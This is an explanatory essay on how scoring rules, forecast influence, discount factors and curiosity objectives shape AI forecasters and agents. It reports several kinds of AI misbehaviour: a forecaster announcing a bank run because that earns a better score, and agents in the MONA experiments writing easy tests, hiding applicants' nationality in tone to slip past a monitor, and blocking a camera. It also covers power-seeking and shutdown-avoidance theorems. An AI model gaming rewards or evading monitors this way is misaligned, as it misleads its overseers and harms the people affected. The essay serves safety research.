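A higher log score is better, and a lower Brier score is better. Both rules are proper, which means that reporting one's true probability earns the best expected score, as long as the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows why this holds for the Brier score by splitting its expected value into two parts. If the event's real chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and forecasters can't change it if their forecasts don't affect the event.

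A forecaster who knows the real probabilities therefore gets the best expected score under every proper rule. However, two proper rules can rank other forecasters in different orders. Suppose forecaster A gives each of four events a 50% chance, forecaster B gives them 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%, and all four happen. A has the better total log score (higher is better), with 4 ln 0.5 = −2.77 against B's 3 ln 0.9 + ln 0.05 = −3.31. But B has the better total Brier score (lower is better), with 3 × 0.01 + 0.9025 = 0.93 against A's 4 × 0.25 = 1.00.

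Nearly all of B's loss under the log score comes from the 5% forecast. Under the log score, the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty that no number of good forecasts can offset. Under the Brier score, the worst possible penalty for one forecast is 1, so three good forecasts can make up for a very bad one.

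The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a reactor accident at 0.01% when it is really 1%, and another puts the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 51%. The Brier score gives these errors almost the same average penalty, about 0.0001 each, while the log score penalizes the reactor error about 180 times as much as the coin error on average.

When a model is too small to get everything right, the developer's choice of scoring rule also determines which errors training prioritizes removing. That choice is a value judgment, because people will act on the forecasts, and how many slightly wrong coin forecasts are as bad as one falsely reassuring reactor forecast cannot be determined from the records. The choice does not give the model a preference for or against accidents.

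Developers cannot express every such judgment and keep the rule proper. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that giving extra weight to one outcome makes any strictly proper rule improper. This happened to the classifier whose training counted tumours double. The weighting can also be unintended. Someone forecasting whether people will land on Mars by 2050 can be paid early only if a landing happens. If the forecaster thinks the chance is 50% and values a late payment at 60% of an early one, the best report under the Brier score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 62.5%.

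### A forecast that causes a bank run

Forecasts of inflation, traffic and epidemics can change what people do. Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after accounting for the effects of announcing it.

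*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw. Suppose that publishing a 2% chance of a run keeps them calm, so that the real chance is 2%, and that publishing 99% alarms them, so that the real chance is 99%. Both forecasts are then self-consistent, and either would be accurate if published.

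Their expected log scores differ, however:

2% forecast: 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98 = −0.098

99% forecast: 0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = −0.056.

A forecaster that maximises its score announces the failure and so brings it about. The Brier score gives the same result, with an expected penalty of 0.0099 for the 99% forecast and 0.0196 for the 2% forecast. The forecaster gains because it now controls *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the score that measures unpredictability, so it needs no preference for bank failures. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, as an extreme case, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

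A system that picks its announcements this way has a preference in the sense used here, since it ranks outcomes by how predictable they are and acts on the ranking. Ordinary training may not produce such a system, because a model trained only on old records never gets a better score by changing an event. Hudson lists ways the behaviour could still appear. A model might search for the answer with the highest expected score, competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts come true, or a habit learned from old records might generalise badly once the model can affect the outcome. These are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them has happened in a deployed forecaster.

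### Choosing among correct forecasts

Even a forecaster with no interest in its score has to announce a prediction. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested that a system could choose without considering the consequences, for example by picking the self-consistent prediction that "commits the least about the future". This most naturally means the forecast nearest to even odds. For the bank above, that forecast is 2%, and the bank probably survives.

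The rule does harm when applied to a slightly different bank, one whose self-consistent forecasts of failure are 1% and 60%. The rule selects the 60% forecast because it is less definite about the future, and this makes failure sixty times as likely as it would be under the 1% forecast. Across a hundred such banks, it would cause about 59 extra failures. The calculation leaves out people's savings, but the effects on savers are just as large.

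Other rules have the same difficulty. Picking the forecast with the lowest chance of failure assumes that failure is bad. Picking the one closest to what would have happened without a forecast favours the status quo, which may be a slow collapse. Drawing lots means accepting the failure some of the time. All the candidates are accurate, so accuracy cannot decide between them, and any rule that selects one also selects which future the announcement will bring about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for the Scientist AI, concedes that even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose. Bengio and colleagues say that in the current design, code outside the predictor makes the choice by explicit, audited criteria.

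Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the system report a set of probabilities so that it doesn't have to choose among self-consistent forecasts. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if reported. Under the proposal, the system reports the smallest set for which, if readers settle on any part of it and act on that part, the resulting chance of success still lies in the set. Heitzig proves that such a smallest set always exists and that it shrinks to a single number when the forecast has no effect on the event.

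The smallest set can leave out some self-consistent answers. If the startup would have a 30% chance with no forecast, and 80% is only precariously self-consistent, the report would typically be a range from 10% to 30%, with no sign that 90% was possible. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that must include every self-consistent forecast, which in this case means a range from at least 10% to 90%. The system no longer chooses, as intended, but the designer still has to choose between a narrow range that leaves out the founder's best prospect and a wide one that tells her little. Her investors also still have to decide what to do with a range.

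### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

The bank's forecaster has so far announced only self-consistent numbers. A score-maximiser that may announce anything will usually exaggerate as well. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank, publishing a probability *p* makes the real chance of a run

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

so the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log score, the best announcement turns out to be about 97%, which produces a real chance of about 94%. Its expected score is −0.25, against −0.33 for an accurate forecast of 90%. Starting from 90%, a small exaggeration costs little, because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the run more certain grows in proportion to the exaggeration.

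The general results depend on a theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. They showed that under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecast, plotted against the probability, is a strictly convex curve, meaning it bends upwards. A point between two others on this curve is always lower than at least one of them. The highest-scoring self-consistent forecast of a yes-or-no event is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability, never one in between, such as 60%.

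Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every self-consistent forecast short of complete certainty, there is a world where that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast short of certainty is optimal.

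They also limit the damage. Let *L* be the forecast's maximum influence, so that with *L* = 0.2, moving the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the real chance by at most 2. For smooth rules and responses, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real chance it produces is at most

*L* × (slope of the convex curve) / (curvature of the convex curve).

The slope is the gain from making the event more predictable, and the curvature measures how much misreporting lowers the expected score. For a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most *L*/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22*L* under the log score. When *L* is 0.2, these limits are 10 and 4.5 percentage points. When *L* is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and dividing the limits by 1 − *L* gives the greatest possible distance from it. For *L* = 0.2, that distance is 12.5 points under the Brier score and 5.6 under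 the log score.

For yes-or-no events, given any *L* and any tolerance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper rule under which every best-scoring forecast is within the tolerance of the real chance. However, the rule's penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when *L* is 1, an error near a probability of 2/3 must count about 4,000 times as much as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained on this rule might forecast badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially in this way. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the forecaster still gains by choosing the highest or the lowest of them, so the rule doesn't make the bank any safer.

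Even this is impossible with three or more outcomes. For any positive *L*, there is a positive error bound that no proper rule can guarantee, and when influence is weak, the smallest bound a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to *L*. With three outcomes, unlike with two, a forecaster can move along a contour, a line of different forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were honest. One can always construct a world in which moving along this line shifts the real probabilities towards a higher score.

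The theorems concern worst cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each, using the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. These were toy worlds with simple linear responses, and they provide little evidence of how strongly real forecasts influence real events.

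*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines fines as a remedy for dishonest forecasts. Its forecaster faces an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. In one version, the forecast pulls the real chance towards itself, and no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, whatever the fine, unless the event was originally certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely. Suppose the original chance is 70%, the forecast pulls it halfway towards the announced number, and the audit catches a misreport with a probability equal to the square of the gap between that number and 70%. Under the Brier score, the best announcement is 80% with a fine of 1 and 71% with a fine of 10. A larger fine shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small misreport carries almost no risk of being caught.

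Paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit works, because the fine is then the only thing the forecaster can affect. But Chan doubts that anyone can fine an algorithm in the same sense, and the audit requires knowing the original chance, which would make the forecaster largely unnecessary.

Chan's second version shows that "honest" can mean different things. In this version, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when supporters of a candidate expected to win stay home on election day. If the candidate's chance of winning was 90% before the forecast, announcing 90% lowers it to 64%. Chan counts 90% as the honest report because it was the chance before the forecast, while Oesterheld and colleagues would count it as 26 points too high.

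Another approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues grade only the gap between the forecast and the chance *p* that it produces, which for the Brier score means removing *p*(1 − *p*). The forecasts of 2% and 99% then tie, and the forecaster gains nothing from the bank's failure. However, the grader has to estimate the real chance from repeated outcomes, which usually aren't available for a single bank.

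When forecasts tie, the choice between them also depends on something other than the score. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that repeatedly fit the forecast to the latest outcomes without rewarding its influence on them. In the bank example with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, repeated fitting moves a starting forecast of 59% down to 10% and one of 61% up to 90%. This is safer than using a forecaster that looks for the most predictable future, but whoever sets the starting value decides, perhaps without knowing it, whether there is a bank run.

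### Forecasting each course of action separately

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic in which a forecast above 50% leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Any lower forecast leads it to do nothing, and the outbreak occurs. Any single probability is therefore wrong, but a pair of conditional forecasts can be right if it predicts few cases with distancing and many without. If the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision, it has no further effect once that decision is fixed.

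However, the forecaster can now lie about the action nobody takes. Hudson retells an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first, and the expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if a forecast can influence the decision in arbitrary ways, no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct conditional forecasts.

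Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Both forecast the outcome of the action the decision-maker takes, so neither gains by making that outcome more predictable, which would raise both scores equally. The decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is, the other can forecast honestly, get that action chosen and score higher. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they really prefer and both forecasts for it are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

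The proof assumes that both forecasters know the real probabilities. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition predicted the outcome of the chosen action well but grew worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the user's benefit levelled off early. Training with competition prevented this and also removed the behaviour from models that had already learned it.

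People then choose the action by their own preferences, which is where advocates of neutral prediction want the judgment to be made, but somebody still has to list the outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace some software. The old system has a 70% chance of success and the new one 75%, so a forecast of only success or failure favours the new one. But the new system has a 20% chance of major failure, compared with 5% for the old one. When the forecast separates major from minor failures, the manager keeps the old system.

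Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably lead a single forecaster to supply the simplest list of outcomes that contains everything relevant, because the manager cannot tell a harmless omission from a harmful one. Adding a second forecaster can solve this problem if that forecaster is rewarded for splitting an outcome in a way that changes the manager's decision. Relevance still depends on how the manager makes decisions, as it should.

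### An oracle that expects nobody to read its answer

In Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the proposal is to cut the link between the forecast and the reward. An oracle in this sense is an AI that can only answer questions. Theirs writes its answer, and then a random device decides what happens to it. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle shuts down beforehand with no reward. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the event and grades the forecast:

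reward = *I* × *S*,

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper score. The oracle earns something only in cases where its answer influenced nobody. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. It gains nothing from causing a bank run, or from persuading its users to release it, provided that it cannot tamper with the automatic grader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would come true if published is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people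 did.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, one in which nobody has read it. This is a serious fault if an investor wants to know what a company will actually earn, but an advantage if the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. For example, an oracle's prediction that a dam will burst if nobody reads the warning is useful because someone who reads it can try to prevent the disaster.

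The automatic system must be able to find out the right answer after an erasure, so the restriction on questions is tighter than it looks. People can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they will test that treatment when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle would predict a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, which brings back the influence that the design was meant to exclude.

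The same reasoning applies to anything else people do after an erasure. Suppose a regulator asks the oracle about a bank, and inspects the bank as a precaution whenever there is an erasure. The oracle then forecasts what will happen to an inspected bank. When there is no erasure, the regulator may read a reassuring forecast and cancel the inspection it depended on.

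## Horizons and how far ahead an objective counts

A developer can grade a forecast as soon as the outcome is known. An agent's actions keep having effects, so whoever writes its objective must also decide how much weight to give later results.

A discount function gives each future step a weight, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of its rewards. The most common kind is geometric discounting, where the designer picks a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away gets weight *γ*^*t*. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as the same reward now, and if *γ* is 0.99, it counts 90% as much.

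The effective horizon is roughly how many steps matter to the agent. One convention is 1/(1 − *γ*), the sum of all the weights, which gives 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Theorists often count the steps until only a small share of the total weight remains. If that share is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

Suppose an agent manages a lake. It can net every fish now for a reward of 20, or take a sustainable catch worth 1 at every step for ever, starting now. The steady catch is worth

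1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*),

which is 10 at a factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The first agent empties the lake and the second preserves it. The choice reverses at 0.95, where the steady catch is worth exactly 20. Both agents have the same reward function and the same beliefs about fish.

The discount factor is a value judgment by the designer, and it is also part of the agent's preferences because the agent acts on it. A curiosity-driven agent needs a discount factor too, because it may have to choose between learning a lot today by dissecting a rare fish and learning a little every day by watching it.

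*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that an agent might discount by *γ* because it has a probability of 1 − *γ* of dying at each step and cares about nothing afterwards. This justification would make the discount factor a matter of fact. A factor of 0.9 would mean a 10% risk of death at each step, which could be checked against records. If the records showed a 1% risk, the rest of the discount would be impatience, which records can't confirm or refute.

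The effective horizon also depends on the length of each step. A robot that makes one decision a second with a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to ten decisions a second and keeps the same discount factor, the horizon shrinks to 10 seconds.

### A number chosen for stable training

Engineers often choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to how much the future should count. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the factor should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it makes neural networks train much more stably, even when the task involves no discounting. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) lists it among the hyperparameters, the settings an engineer tunes. Lower values make training converge faster but risk short-sighted policies.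 According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), they can also help when data are scarce.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) measured the trade-off in choosing a discount factor for agents that adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Larger factors eased the problems of planning far ahead but made learning less stable. With one reward design, learning was most effective at 0.99, the usual default.

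An engineer can defend a low discount factor as a training aid if the lake's owners have separately said they want fish for ever and the finished agent is tested against that aim. An emptied lake then counts as an error that somebody can correct. If nobody has stated the aim separately, the factor is the only statement of how much the future counts, and an engineer who lowers it from 0.99 to 0.9 to smooth a training curve has, probably without noticing, decided to empty the lake.

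### Plans that the agent abandons

Some discount functions are time-inconsistent, meaning they make an agent change its plans although it has learned nothing new. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Lattimore and Hutter prove that discounting is time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent later gives to future rewards are proportional to those it gave them at the start. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. A fixed final date also allows time-consistency, because the date does not move as the agent approaches it.

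A horizon that moves with the agent can be disastrous. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically by a factor of 0.9 per step waits twice and takes the 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games have rewards like these.

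Time-consistency still leaves the designer plenty of choice. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a consistent function whose effective horizon grows, making the agent more far-sighted with age. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, rule this out for their exploring agent because their proof that it eventually performs as well as possible needs a bounded horizon. The proof gives no reason to think that such a horizon is a good one.

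### Why long horizons favour open options

A longer horizon can also give agents with very different goals a common reason to act alike. Suppose an agent can shut itself down permanently or walk into a hall, then go to any of three rooms and stay there. Each of these states has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. An agent with a discount factor close to 0 compares shutdown only with the hall, so it prefers shutdown for half of the possible reward assignments. An agent with a discount factor close to 1 compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, so it prefers shutdown for only a quarter of the assignments, or 1% if there are 99 rooms.

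*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version that doesn't need random rewards. The proof covers every way of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once some pairs of states swap names, then the first action, which offers more options, is optimal for at least as many reassignments as the second. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, and no third action that leads to the same futures.

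This version holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. A second version compares only the situations in which the agent could end up, and covers far more environments. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes, so staying alive is best for most reward functions. The second version assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the longest possible horizon. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with discount factors near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

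They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the argument to any system whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes. The second difficulty remains, and is central to Thorstad's criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent maximises its own rewards, not reassignments of them, so a count of reassignments is little help in predicting what any particular agent will do.

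Thorstad illustrates this with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state and is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there, so one could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but in that case the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown either.

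The objection is strong against using the theorem as a forecast, because the number of states on each side depends on how finely someone divides up the world. It is weaker against the underlying point, because an agent with a long project usually needs to keep running. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of that point and argues that it predicts behaviour better where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad adds that wanting to keep one's options open is far from wanting to disempower humanity.

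### Counting only the present step

If long horizons create these incentives, a designer can try myopic training, which sets the discount factor to 0 so that training rewards each action only for what it earns at that step. But the agent then no longer learns to prepare for later steps.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its target is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. At each step the agent receives

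reward = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum for one step at a time. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful. It gains nothing from a first step that merely sets up a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it got a high measured reward for bad code. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

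In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113, it listed the figures approvingly, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it warned that they left "very little disposable income". The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, found almost nothing to penalise. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

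The third was a grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for the neural-network version and confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. The MONA agent did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in a simpler version. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

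The safeguard depends on where approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan decision, the hidden signals returned. Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand, a restriction related to the Scientist AI's ban on outcome feedback. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. A system trained with MONA would probably never find a move like the one AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

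The main grid experiment used perfect approval, which real overseers won't give. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has hardly learned anything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

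Even with perfect approval, MONA is not goal-neutral. It moves the judgment about the future from the discount factor to the overseer, who has to decide which prospects count as an improvement. The judgment is at least easier to find and argue about there.

### Horizons that lengthen by accident

Setting the discount factor to 0 in the code doesn't guarantee a myopic system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −1/2, but a truly myopic agent defects because it ignores the next reward.

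Agents with ordinary myopic training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often cooperated. The inner training still ignored later rewards, but the outer loop selected agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

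It happened even when the outer loop acted after every step, so that its horizon was no longer than the agents'. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperators tend to have higher scores. The same correlation caused errors in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop. Q-learning settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers set up the starting conditions to allow it.

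A second test used a pure predictor. It had to forecast two numbers, and the best forecast for both was 0. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying at the next step, which made that other number easier to predict. Predictors trained in the ordinary way gave the accurate forecast, while those trained with the outer loop often gave the false one, which reduced their accuracy at that step but made later forecasting easier.

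As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its investment. In both tests this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. There, an outer loop that selected for accurate predictions of clicks made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests and drove some types of reader away faster. The simulation assumed that articles change readers, so it shows only that selection can amplify such an effect.

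Other researchers deliberately lengthen the outer loop's horizon. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) treats an outer loop's myopia as a defect and corrects it by training towards a target that reflects how learning will continue. That is reasonable if the aim is faster learning, but it would undermine a design whose safety depends on myopia.

An outer loop can be a manual process rather than software. A company runs one when it trains several versions of a forecaster and keeps whichever did best last quarter, even if it trained every version only to get the next forecast right.

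## Curiosity and empowerment as objectives without a task

A discount factor only weights rewards, and in most reinforcement learning a person decides what earns a reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau pointed out that AIXI, for example, depends on rewards from a "teacher" who defines its task. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

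### Surprise and information

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a model class, the set of hypotheses it will consider about its environment, and a prior weight *w* for each of them. Its forecast of an observation *e* is the weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts:

ξ(*e*) = Σ *w*(ν) · ν(*e*),

where ν(*e*) is the probability that the hypothesis ν gives to *e*.

The entropy-seeking version, or Shannon agent, earns more the more an observation surprises it:

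reward = −log₂ ξ(*e*).

An agent rewarded for surprise gets 3 bits of reward for an observation it gave a 1-in-8 chance. Its expected reward is the entropy of its forecast, which measures how unpredictable the next observation is.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the information-seeking version, or KL agent. Its reward is the fall in its own uncertainty:

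reward = entropy of *w* before the observation − entropy of *w* after it,

where the entropy of *w* is −Σ *w*(ν) log₂ *w*(ν). *AIXIjs* (2017) derives the expected value of this reward, which is

Σ *w*(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a hypothesis's forecast is from the average forecast. The KL agent therefore looks for observations that its hypotheses forecast differently.

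A coin example shows the difference between the two agents. Suppose an agent knows either that a coin is fair, or that it always lands the same way up, but not which way.

| What the agent believes | Entropy of the first flip | Expected information gain from the first flip | Entropy of each later flip | Expected information gain from each later flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
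| Always heads or always tails, 50:50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Always heads or always tails, 99:1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0 |

The Shannon agent will flip the fair coin forever, while the KL agent gains nothing from flipping it. Both value a single flip of the second coin. The third coin may be physically identical to the second, but flipping it is worth about a twelfth as much because the prior is different.

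*AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". Those choices can determine what the agent does. Suppose a KL agent can drain one of two lakes to see whether a certain fish lives at the bottom. If its prior is 50:50 for the northern lake and 99:1 for the southern one, it drains the northern lake. If the designer swaps the priors, it drains the southern one. The agent gets the evidence that would show which prior was better only after it has drained a lake.

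The model class matters in the same way. If a designer gives the agent 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the beetles in a wood and two about the songs of a village, finding the right hypothesis is worth 10 bits for the beetles and 1 bit for the songs. An agent whose only hypothesis is that a coin is fair learns nothing from a thousand heads in a row, because it has no other hypothesis to consider.

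*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested this dependence in small mazes containing a dispenser that pays out at random. With a narrow model class, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. Once it finds the dispenser, the KL agent has nothing left to learn and wanders at random, while the Shannon agent stays to watch the payouts, the only thing it still can't predict. Widening the model class, while keeping the same reward formula, makes the agent uncertain about every tile. In one such run, the KL agent ignored the dispenser and explored more than 90% of the maze.

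Even a technical step can reverse which action an agent prefers. The universal prior's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely hypotheses and two actions. The first action reveals which hypothesis is true but produces an observation only 10% of the time. The second produces an observation 50% of the time but reveals nothing. With the raw probabilities, the Shannon agent values the revealing action at 0.43 bits and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it picks the uninformative one. If the designer rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the values become 1 and 0, and the agent picks the revealing one.

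Knowledge-seeking has an unusual advantage over ordinary rewards. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, Orseau argues that an agent cannot fake knowledge. If it plants a message for itself, it already knows what the message says. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. The box undermines agents that seek rewards, goals or accurate predictions, because each can show itself whatever scores best, but it doesn't undermine the knowledge-seeking agent.

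Orseau and colleagues prove that the KL agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. An agent that explores thoroughly enough to try everything eventually ends up destroyed or incapacitated. These results protect only the agent's learning, so the agent could still drain a lake if it would learn from doing so.

### The noisy television

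Orseau concedes in the interview that the 2011 agent might watch television static forever, because it treats noise as information. Practical curiosity methods have had the same problem. In 1991 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, so that it would seek what it did not yet understand.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. A network predicted what the agent would see after each action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. The curious agents outscored a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network represented the screen. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents played both sides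 of two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

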